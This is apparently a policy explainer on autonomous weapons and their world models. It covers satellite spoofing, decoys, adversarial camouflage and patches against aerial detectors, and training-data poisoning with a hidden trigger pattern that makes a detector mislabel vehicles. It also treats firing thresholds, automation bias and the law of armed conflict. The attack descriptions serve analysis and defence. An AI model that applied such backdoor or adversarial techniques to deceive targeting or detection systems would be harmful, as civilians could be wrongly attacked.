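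The computer can also compare the satellite position with the ground below. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia's Geran drones can compare the view with stored map images. Russia has begun fitting Gerans with magnetometers, which work as compasses, according to *Ukraine finds Russia’s Geran drones fitted with a compass* (Katola, 2026). A compass gives only a direction, while terrain images can correct a position that has drifted, unless the drone is over water or snow has covered the landmarks. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, considers Russia's new optical and inertial systems still imperfect, according to *Нові технології російських дронів* (InternetUA, 2026).

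Other checks examine the signal itself. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a single ground transmitter sends all its counterfeits from one direction. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* describes how to detect the unnatural pattern this creates in signal strengths, which ordinary receivers already measure. Europe's Galileo satellites have also offered signed civilian navigation messages since 2025, and the US military uses encrypted GPS signals. A signature makes a message hard to forge, but it doesn't prove that the signal came directly from the satellite. A genuine message that arrives one microsecond late makes the satellite appear 300 metres farther away.

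### Decoys and camouflage

A decoy can mislead a weapon without any false signal. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. People and their drones found those targets, not autonomous weapons, but a classifier that relies on a camera could make the same mistake. A missile wasted on a decoy benefits the decoy's owner, but it may be disastrous for anyone living nearby.

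Comparing different types of sensor helps, because a wooden decoy has no warm engine and reflects radar differently from a steel launcher. Suppose 90% of decoys look real to a camera and 20% look real to a thermal imager. If the two sensors' errors are independent, only 18% of decoys pass both checks. But a real launcher that has been parked all night is cold too, and a more expensive decoy may include a heater.

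Camouflage can cause the opposite error, in which the world model omits a real object. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested clothing patterns designed to hide people from detection software. In tests on computer-generated people, the software's average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) fell from 0.70 with random patterns to 0.26 with optimised patterns in the same colours.

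The researchers tested the patterns only in simulation and left real clothing for later work. The patterns also worked against other detectors, though much less well against some, and changing the colours removed most of the effect. Real dyes, mud and folds might therefore weaken it considerably. A thermal imager that detects body heat would be a useful second check.

### Images altered to mislead a classifier

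Small changes to an object can also change how a recognition program classifies it. Popular Science describes an experiment in which a paper label reading "iPod" led a program to identify an apple as an iPod. Causing such errors is harder when the camera is on an aircraft, because distance blurs the pattern on the object and the viewing angle keeps changing.

Three recent projects tested adversarial patterns against aerial vision systems. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested patterned decals on vehicle roofs. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed sheets on and around real cars. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) flew drones that follow a person and had that person open a patterned umbrella.

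| Test | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Roof decal, Shrestha and colleagues | simulation, camera almost overhead | succeeded in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, 4% at 50 to 63 metres |
| The same decal, printed | photographs of model vehicles | no success in 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range of heights |
| Roof sheet, Woo and Lee | real cars filmed from about 40 metres | detector's score for the car fell to 20–34% of normal |
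| Umbrella, Xie and colleagues | real flights | drones came close enough to crash or for someone to capture them |

The printed decal failed in all 21 pictures, but this could have happened by chance even if it worked as well as in the matching simulation, where it succeeded 12.1% of the time. At that rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time, and the pictures weren't fully independent because they showed only seven poses. Shrestha and colleagues therefore conclude only that the real success rate is probably below 13.3%.

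Woo and Lee show that simulation can mislead, using physical measurements they credit to an earlier study. Strips placed around the car worked best in simulation, cutting the detector's score by 86%, but outdoors they worked less well than sheets on the roof. Much of the roof sheets' effect came from covering a substantial part of the roof, whatever the pattern. In the digital tests, a random pattern lowered average precision from 56 to 20 on a scale of 100, and the optimised pattern lowered it to 6.

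The umbrella tests are better evidence that altered images can affect a moving machine. The pattern made the drones miscalculate their distance from the person. It worked every time against drones whose software the researchers knew, and also affected three commercial models. But these drones normally follow people from within 20 metres, and they were following a person already chosen, so the tests don't show what would happen to a weapon searching for targets from a kilometre away.

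Looking from a second angle can expose many of these tricks. In the decal simulation, the attack succeeded 29% of the time when the camera was almost overhead, but never when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. Software can also check whether an object's size and position change plausibly between frames, but this might miss the pattern Xie and colleagues made, which they designed to stay consistent. A laser or radar would measure the distance without using the camera image.

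### Corrupted training data

An enemy can also slip mislabelled pictures into the classifier's training data before the weapon leaves the factory. Developers often start from public picture collections or networks that somebody else trained, and they can't inspect everything by hand.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested this threat at the Dutch institute TNO on a detector that distinguishes civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small pattern to some training pictures and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. They then measured how often the pattern made the trained detector mistake other objects for military trucks, which could lead a weapon to target a civilian car.

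The attack succeeded at most 10% of the time when 20% of the pictures were corrupted, and up to 52% of the time when 40% were. In that last run, however, the detector's score on clean pictures fell from 94 to 72 out of 100, which any ordinary test should reveal. The detector also mislabelled many pictures that didn't contain the pattern, so the wrong labels alone may have caused much of the damage.

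This was a digital experiment on only 1,456 pictures. It suggests that crude corruption is easy to notice, but it doesn't show that better-hidden corruption would be easy to notice too.

The team also built a screening network that compresses and rebuilds ordinary pictures. It rebuilds unusual patches badly, so a large error in one part of a picture is a warning sign. On the military pictures, the network scored a randomly chosen corrupted picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 94% of the time.

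Screening training pictures for corruption can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are corrupted, and the screen catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags 575 pictures, of which only 80 are corrupted. A person could check all 575 in about an hour and a half at ten seconds each. False alarms are therefore much easier to handle during training than in flight, unless the developers are retraining overnight, as Maven's developers sometimes did for Ukraine.

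### Where the data came from

Developers can also keep records, called provenance, of where each picture came from, who labelled it and which programs changed it. If some of a supplier's pictures turn out to be corrupt, the developers can find the rest of that supplier's pictures and every classifier trained on them. Without provenance, they may have to discard the whole collection.

Reports that reach a weapon need a record of where they came from, because agreement between reports adds little evidence when they share an origin. Suppose 2% of the vehicles in an area are launchers, and a source is nine times as likely to report "launcher" for a real launcher as for another vehicle. One such report raises the odds from 2:98 to 18:98, a 16% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, which gives a 94% chance. If two of the three repeat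 the first, the chance is still 16%.

Provenance can reveal copied reports, but it is less useful when separate sensors have the same weakness. Three drones can film the same wooden decoy launcher and each send a signed, unaltered report of it. If they all receive the same false satellite signal, they may also report the same coordinates, 600 metres off. A record that lists only the three drones makes their reports look independent, so it should also include each drone's positioning method and sensor type.

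People who rely on a report often can't check any of this. Arthur Holland Michel, a UN researcher, gave Popular Science the example of a deceived reconnaissance drone that marks an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who receive that assessment may have no time to find the mistake, which could reach them even if every message between them and the drone had a valid signature.

### Strict and loose checks

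A check strict enough to stop most false data also rejects some true data. Take the satellite test again, with its standard deviation of 5 metres, and suppose a false signal shifts one reading by 20 metres:

| Allowed difference | True readings rejected | False readings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 4.6% | 2% |
| 15 metres | 0.3% | 16% |
| 25 metres | fewer than one in a million | 84% |

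With one reading per second, the strictest gate rejects a true reading about every 22 seconds. A single rejection does little harm because the next reading arrives a second later. A long run of rejections is more dangerous, and can happen, for instance, after a gust of wind that the motion model doesn't allow for. The position estimate then gets older and less certain. The gate normally widens with uncertainty, so a false reading may eventually pass.

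Strict checks on objects leave fewer of them in the world model. A rule that two sensors must confirm every object removes many decoys and echoes, but it also removes a person behind a truck whom only the thermal imager can detect. The computer then treats the ground behind the truck as empty.

It therefore makes sense to require strong evidence before labelling a vehicle as a launcher, but to accept weak evidence that people or a clinic may be nearby. Under this rule, the villager's unsigned phone call is enough to add the clinic to the model provisionally. The enemy can exploit this by reporting clinics that don't exist, so somebody has to review these entries, and a commander may lose real targets in the meantime. Losing a target is usually less harmful than hitting a real clinic, but it may not be if the target is about to fire at a town.

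### When sources conflict

If two sources disagree, averaging them can be a poor choice. If the satellite receiver places the weapon 600 metres east of the position estimated from terrain pictures, the average is 300 metres from both and probably wrong. The computer can instead keep both possibilities until a new observation supports one, or drop the suspect source and record a larger uncertainty.

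The larger uncertainty then has to affect the decision to attack. In the earlier check for protected places, the weapon's position had a standard deviation of 40 metres, and the target had to be at least 276 metres from the clinic. If the computer drops the satellite signal and the standard deviation rises to 200 metres, the required distance becomes

150 + 3 × √(8² + 200² + 10²) = 751 metres

The vehicle in track 0417 is only 640 metres from the clinic, so the weapon must hold fire until it has a better position.

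Other conflicts need different responses:

| Conflict | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The camera picture fits a launcher, but the engine is cold | leave the type unresolved and look from another angle |
| Two signed reports give a vehicle opposite allegiances | treat it as possibly friendly and ask an operator |
| An unsigned report places a clinic where the no-strike list has none | hold fire there until someone has checked |

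Designers can't write a rule for every deception. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, expects autonomous systems to have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A weapon therefore also needs a default action for conflicting data that no rule covers. It can circle while it gathers more data, return, or come down in an empty area chosen before launch, although it may be unable to return or reach that area if it can no longer determine its position reliably.

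Recent attacks on Kyiv suggest a much more dangerous default. Beskrestnov said in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that two zones of electronic interference block drones that depend on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city. He said on 2 December that the interference forces Russian drones to select targets with their on-board systems (NV, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*). Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* that drones knocked off target now strike wherever they happen to be.

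If Beskrestnov is right that the drones select their own targets, they are autonomous weapons being used over a city, at least after they lose their way. His account comes from one side in the war, and we can't tell from a damaged building whether the software mistook it for a military target or attacked it without identifying anything.

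## How does an error in the model become an attack, and what can stop it?

A false entry in the world model causes harm only when a person or a weapon acts on it. Suppose the vehicle in track 0417 is really a goods truck carrying irrigation pipes, and a loitering munition programmed to attack missile launchers is circling nearby. From above, the pipes look like launch tubes, so the classifier gives "launcher" a score of 0.82. The designers have allowed the munition to attack at any score above 0.80.

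### From a wrong label to the next attack

| Stage | What happens | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Label | the classifier records the truck as a launcher | another type of sensor, or a view from the side |
| Target selection | the computer finds that the track fits the permitted type and area | a narrower area or a stricter target profile |
| Decision to fire | 0.82 is above the threshold | a higher threshold, or a person who has to approve |
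| Dive | the munition flies at the truck for 20 seconds | an order to abort, or a last look that shows pipes |
| Damage report | a drone films the wreck, and its software reports a destroyed launcher | a person who examines the wreck |
| Update | the model removes one enemy launcher | a rule that keeps the result provisional |

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) treats damage assessment as the last phase of targeting, but notes that in practice the phases overlap, and earlier and later phases influence each other.

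The damage report on the pipe truck can repeat the original mistake. A burnt truck with pipes still lying on it looks much like a burnt launcher. If the drone uses the same classifier as the munition, it will probably give the wreck the same label the munition gave the truck.

The false report then makes the model worse. If a real launcher is nearby, commanders may stop looking for it. Developers may add the truck's picture to the training set as a confirmed launcher, so the next load of pipes gets an even higher score.

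Launchers will also seem more common than they are. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the classifier flagged 67, of which 18 were military. If the weapons attack all 67 and every damage report repeats the classifier's label, the records will show a base rate of 6.7% instead of 2%. A computer that uses those records will calculate that 56% of its flags are correct, when the true figure is still 27%.

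Designers can break this loop by keeping each result provisional until evidence from outside the classifier supports it. For example, burning missile fuel looks different from burning diesel, so the fire after a strike can help show whether the target was a launcher. An end to rocket fire from the area is weaker evidence, because the real launcher may have moved.

### How sure should the weapon be?

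The threshold introduced earlier comes from comparing two expected costs. If p is the probability that the target is lawful, L the weight given to a wrongful attack (called W earlier) and M the weight given to a missed target, firing costs (1 − p) × L on average and holding fire costs p × M. Firing is therefore better only if

p > L / (L + M)

If L is 99 times M, the threshold is 99%, as before. Firing at a target that is 82% likely to be lawful then has an expected loss of 0.18 × 99M, or about 18M, compared with 0.82M for holding fire. The munition's threshold of 80% would make sense only if a wrongful attack were four times as bad as a missed launcher.

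Even 82% is too high for the chance that the vehicle is a hostile launcher, because it covers only the vehicle's type. The record lists a 90% chance that the vehicle is hostile. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.82 × 0.90, or 74%.

The threshold is meaningless if the confidence score is uncalibrated. In the US Air Force test described earlier, the program reported 90% confidence but was right only about 25% of the time. If a weapon used that program with a threshold of 85%, its designers would believe they had treated a wrongful attack as at least 5.7 times as bad as a miss (0.85/0.15). But the weapon would carry out about three wrongful attacks for every lawful one, which makes sense only if a wrongful attack is at most a third as bad as a miss. Raising the threshold might not help, since an overconfident classifier can also give wrong answers a score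 of 99%.

Testers can measure calibration, but they can't determine L and M by testing. The choice of L and M depends on how much an army values the lives of strangers compared with those of its own soldiers, and on what the target is about to do. If a launcher is preparing to fire at a town, a commander might multiply M by ten, which lowers the threshold from 99% to 91%. People living beside the launcher might object to the lower threshold, though people in the town would probably accept it.

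Governments already set such thresholds, though usually in words rather than numbers. The American rule for Somalia required near certainty, a very high threshold, and the Trump administration lowered it. Israel has used Lavender, a decision-support system, to search for suspected fighters in Gaza. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) suggest in *What is Human in Judgment?* that its use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If so, the commanders had decided how much error to tolerate. An engineer who types 0.80 into a settings file makes the same kind of decision, perhaps without realising it, so someone who answers to the public should choose the number.

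### When many weapons share a flaw

Suppose 200 trucks carry irrigation pipes through a war zone. If soldiers decide what to attack, each truck might face a 5% risk that a tired crew mistakes it for a launcher. The soldiers would attack about 10 trucks, and rarely more than 17.

Now suppose munitions make the decisions, all with the same classifier, and there is a 5% chance that this classifier mistakes pipes for launch tubes. The munitions again attack 10 trucks on average, but there is a 95% chance that they attack none and a 5% chance that they attack all 200.

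Few commanders would be indifferent between the two, even though the average is the same, because 200 burning trucks in one afternoon could overwhelm every hospital in the area or widen the war.

Speed makes a shared flaw more dangerous. The number of wrongful attacks is roughly the rate of attack multiplied by the time people need to notice the mistake and stop it. If people take three hours to stop the attacks, munitions that hit 40 trucks an hour will destroy 120, while munitions that hit two an hour will destroy six. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly argues in a 2026 paper that the speed and volume that make autonomous targeting useful also let errors spread faster than people can catch them.

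Conventional software can also have shared flaws, as when the Patriot's clock fault affected both Israeli and American batteries. But engineers could trace that fault to a few lines of code, whereas the cause of a neural network's error may be spread over millions of weights.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply, with good reason, that developers can correct a shared flaw everywhere once they find it. Across ten convoys of 200 trucks each, soldiers who keep making the same scattered mistakes would attack about 100 trucks in all. If developers correct the classifier after the first convoy, the munitions' average total would stay at 10.

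Correcting the model depends on somebody finding the flaw. If 200 damage reports all describe destroyed launchers, the operation looks like a success even if the reports are wrong. The correction also has to reach the weapons, and that took ten days for the Patriots at Dhahran. An army can reduce the risk by sending ten of the 200 munitions first and having people examine the wrecks before it sends the rest.

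### Limits, abstaining and recall

Sending only ten munitions is an operational limit, a restriction that people set before activation. Some of these limits depend more on the world model than others.

| Limit on | How it helps | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | caps the damage even if every label is wrong | a simple count |
| Duration | gives entries less time to go out of date | the weapon's clock |
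| Area | keeps the weapon away from towns | the weapon's estimate of its own position |
| Target type | excludes most objects that civilians own | the classifier |

A limit on target type can't protect the pipe truck, because the classifier has already labeled it a permitted target. An area limit can fail if an enemy spoofs the satellite signal. A limit on the number of attacks is much harder to defeat, but even one attack can kill a bus full of people.

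Area limits can still make a classifier's flags much more reliable. If planners confine the classifier from the earlier example to an area where half of the vehicles are military, the share of correct flags rises from 27% to 95% without any change to the software. The long use of Phalanx guns at sea is consistent with this, but no public trial appears to have compared the same weapon with and without such limits. The limits also have a military drawback, since a launcher can escape by driving across the boundary.

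Abstaining when the classifier's confidence is below 99% would save the pipe truck, but it wouldn't help if the classifier were 99% confident and wrong. Abstaining therefore works best alongside limits that don't depend on the confidence score.

Recall requires a working link and a person who notices the error in time. An operator would have to recognise the pipes on the video, decide to recall the munition and send the order during its 20-second dive. Jamming would prevent recall, yet Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jammed communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a weapon that needs an operator becomes useless without a link. Designers could make the munition abort unless it keeps receiving permission, but an enemy could then make it abort by jamming the link.

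Even with a link, organisations can be slow to stop an attack. At Kunduz, headquarters realised the mistake 17 minutes after the hospital charity called an American officer. Near the USS Gettysburg, the ceasefire order took almost five minutes. Human crews were firing in both cases, so these delays only indicate how long people might take to recall an autonomous weapon.

### Would a person catch the error?

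A person can approve each attack in advance, or supervise a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it. Either safeguard can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

In the most relevant military experiment, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from a 2022 survey in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

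The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

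The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. They were also more likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference, since cadets differ from other young people in many ways.

The last row seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, when there was no reason to switch. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 519, close to the study's count of 516. This could explain the row's result, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as a sign that people often reject good advice. The 3.9% and 9.0% for wrong advice are low for a similar reason, because those shares also count rounds in which the advice was right. Among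 rounds with wrong advice, the adjusted rates are about twice as high.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight pictures of places, each marked for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could change before deciding whether to launch a simulated missile.

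When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Making the robot look more human had only a small effect.

These participants weren't soldiers and had no way to check their memory as it faded, so it was reasonable to defer to a robot that might be more accurate. The cadets could check the aircraft's features again in the guide, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results.

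People can miss a system's errors even when they are able to check its output. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing ratings from a supposed AI. Those ratings were correct for the first ten scans, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. On those 12, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. An officer may similarly miss an error made by targeting software that has been right all week.

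A simple warning that an AI can be wrong may not help much at first. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted patterns of dark and light cells. On cases the AI got wrong, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who hadn't been warned and 4% for people working without AI. In a later phase, the error rate was 15% for the warned group and 24% for the unwarned group.

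Another idea, proposed in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice so that they defer to it less. Holbrook and colleagues used that order, and most participants still deferred when the robot disagreed. Answering first may help, but it is clearly not enough when people are unsure of their own answer.

None of these experiments reproduces supervising an autonomous weapon. Supervisors typically err by doing nothing while the weapon attacks the wrong object, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that testing a model reveals little about how people behave under time pressure and in a military hierarchy. The Tornado's loss illustrates both limits, because the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and their training encouraged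 them to trust the system.

#### How much time does a person need?

Reports about Gaza differ on how long people spent on each target. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats accounts of officers approving a system's output in as little as twenty seconds. Kahn and colleagues think reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Both rely on other people's reporting, so neither settles the matter.

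The pressure on reviewers is easier to establish. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that, with the Maven Smart System, 20 people in a US Army corps did the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, promising that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. That promise can be kept even if each person has far less time for each decision.

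Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on a marked ambulance. But it is less time than the cadets had to compare a few wing shapes. It is not nearly enough to find out whether a site labelled a naval base is now a school.

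### The argument over human judgment

On 16 September 2026, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission heard five witnesses on military AI. They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. The radiologists' results support that concern. The cadets' results suggest that good training and a way to check the answer might reduce it.

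Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bill from July would require human oversight or approval of intentionally lethal force, and would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The verification requirement is more promising because it gives the reviewer something besides the software's answer to consider, but it would work only if the source were independent. At Minab, an officer who checked Maven's recommendation against the official target database would have found the same wrong label.

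Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would prevent some errors but, depending on how states interpreted it, might also discourage the use of software that checks target lists for schools.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, uses a mistake made by soldiers to argue for human judgment. Twenty hours into a firefight in August 2009, intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

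Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but objects to letting them decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers judge which it is from behaviour and context, while a computer only compares patterns.

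The story doesn't favour either side as clearly as Ramos suggests. The reports all agreed, so an autonomous weapon with the same information would probably have fired too. The reports may not have been independent, since men who expected an enemy could have mistaken any movement for one. A computer that held fire until it had accounted for every friendly position might have done better, if it had those positions.

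The strongest argument against requiring a human decision is that it could lead to worse results. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 5 of every 100 objects they engage, and an autonomous weapon in the same conditions wrongly attacks 2. Requiring a human decision would then cause three more wrongful attacks per hundred, regardless of what the computer understands. A weapon can also wait longer before firing than a frightened soldier can, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. And if jamming cuts every link, an army that must approve each shot could lose to one that doesn't have to, leaving the people it is defending exposed.

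This argument is hard to rebut if the numbers are right, but nobody has published such numbers for ground combat. Ramos believes that more data and computing power won't close the gap. That is a strong claim about a fast-improving technology. Researchers could test part of it by showing soldiers and software the same street scenes and comparing their errors. Until they do, the case for autonomy is much stronger at sea than in a town.

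Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the steps leading to an attack and AI that controls them. Ramos's proposal would use AI for support. People could still identify who made the decision, which better accuracy can't ensure. After the shooting in 2009, Ramos immediately told the commander whose decision it had been.

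## What does the law require when the model may be wrong?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires people to take care over what they attack. A careful commander can still be wrong, so an attack on the wrong object is not automatically illegal.

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 member states. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members, but customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as binding, imposes many of the same duties on them. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the rules on distinction and proportionality bind the United States as customary law. Sari says the duty to verify targets is customary law too.

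| Rule | What people must do | What it depends on in the world model | Does custom bind other states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Article 48) | attack only fighters and military objectives | type and allegiance | yes |
| Doubt (Articles 50 and 52) | treat a person as a civilian if in doubt, and presume that a normally civilian object, such as a school, is not in military use | uncertainty about status | disputed |
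| Verification (Article 57) | do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful | the whole track | yes |
| Cancellation (Article 57) | stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection | updates after launch | yes |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | people and protected places nearby | yes |
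| Weapons review (Article 36) | determine whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances | tests of the sensors and classifier | disputed |

These rules mainly protect civilians and enemies who are wounded or surrendering. If a battery mistakenly shoots down a friendly jet, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, the case normally falls under a state's own military law.

Until July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that customary international law contained no presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. The revision issued that month tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

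The presumption for objects in Article 52 is also narrow. It covers doubt about whether a normally civilian object is in military use, for example whether soldiers are firing from a school. The doubt about track 0417 is whether the vehicle is a launcher at all. On a literal reading, the duty to verify covers that doubt better than the presumption does.

The United States doesn't accept Article 36 as binding, but its army's own regulation requires legal reviews of weapons. States that are bound by the article and states that aren't both face the harder question of whether retraining a classifier makes a weapon "new". A substantial change should probably trigger another review, but lawyers haven't agreed on what "substantial" means, either here or in the Pentagon's rule on renewed approval.

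### How much doubt is too much?

The duty to do "everything feasible" is a duty to make an effort. Sari writes that the states drafting the protocol rejected an absolute duty to ensure correct identification because they thought it unrealistic. What is feasible depends on the time available, the risk to the attacker's own forces and the other demands on its drones and analysts.

States have not agreed on how much doubt may remain after that effort. The standards below come from Sari's comparison of military manuals and legal commentaries. The last column shows how each applies to the 74% chance that track 0417 is a hostile launcher.

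| Standard | Source | Is 74% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Even slight doubt requires more information | Red Cross commentary on the protocol | no |
| Reasonable certainty | France and Spain | probably not |
| The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial | United Kingdom | unclear |
| More likely than not | Norway | yes |
| An honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation | United States | possibly |

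Whoever sets a weapon's firing threshold has to turn one of these phrases into a number, and court rulings offer little help. Israel's Supreme Court, for example, has described the burden on an attacking army only as "heavy".

Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the danger if the identification is wrong. This is close to the earlier firing formula, which compares the consequences of a wrongful attack with those of a missed target.

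The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is more sceptical of numbers, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the legal definitions of combatants and military objectives can't be entirely reduced to a quantitative formula. This argument has some merit. A calibrated classifier can estimate the chance that a vehicle is a launcher, but it can't determine whether destroying an abandoned launcher would still bring the "definite military advantage" that Article 52 requires.

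A single probability can also hide who bears the risk. Trumbull imagines a munition that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. In an area with 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it would flag 99 armoured vehicles and one bus, so 99% of its flags would be right. That would satisfy most of the standards in the table, but each bus would still have a one-in-ten chance of being flagged as a target. If the area instead had 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, only about half of the flags would be right.

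Trumbull suggests using the munition at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, and fitting a smaller warhead in towns. These measures would reduce the danger considerably. But an empty school bus is still a civilian object, and families may flee a war in buses at night. The 500-foot rule also works only if the weapon has a correct list of schools, which American planners did not have for Minab.

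### Who verifies a target that nobody has seen?

When operators activate an autonomous weapon, they usually know what kind of object it will attack but not which one. The ICRC concludes that they must assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and time the weapon is active, and allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. On this view, each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. The ICRC compares this with laying mines, because the treaty on mines applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay the mines.

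Nobody could assess every possible strike by a weapon that roams over a city for a day. The ICRC accepts this, so it wants tight limits on targets, area and duration.

Sari argues that even with such limits, people can't finish verifying a target before activation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Selecting a target takes several stages. People choose a class of object and write the profile, and the weapon then finds a particular object that fits.
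2. The duty to verify applies to that particular object. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't show whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.
3. Verification means gathering information, judging its reliability, applying the legal category, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked.
4. At activation the weapon has not yet found an object. People can settle the legal category in advance, but they can't confirm the status of an object nobody has identified.
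5. The confirmation must therefore happen after activation. If a person does it for a particular object, that person has selected the target, and the weapon is no longer selecting it autonomously.
6. If only people may verify targets, every autonomous weapon is therefore illegal. Neither the ICRC nor most states accept that conclusion, so they should also give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments.

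Sari argues that Article 57 does not require humans to carry out its precautions themselves. The duty falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, but they may choose the tools they use to fulfil it. Software that holds fire below a suitable confidence level can apply the rule on doubt, even though it does not experience doubt as humans do.

Other things being equal, people must take part in verifying a target if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine can. Sari would allow full delegation to the machine only if it can verify targets well enough to meet the legal standard on doubt and the military benefit of using it outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

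Weapons differ in how much of the work the machine takes over. The Harpy recognises a radar by its transmissions, which Sari treats as the feature that defines this class of target. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon with image recognition, instead relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. Its operator normally assigns a target, but Sari considers a version that searches an area for several types of target. That version's verification would be only as reliable as the learned features.

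#### Does the argument work?

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. If a navy closes an area of sea and confirms that all six ships inside are enemy warships before activating the weapon, people have already checked every ship it could attack. Verification can then be complete at activation, at least until another vessel enters. The ICRC could fairly reply that its proposed limits are meant to create such conditions. Sari's objection is much stronger when the weapon operates over farmland where trucks come and go.

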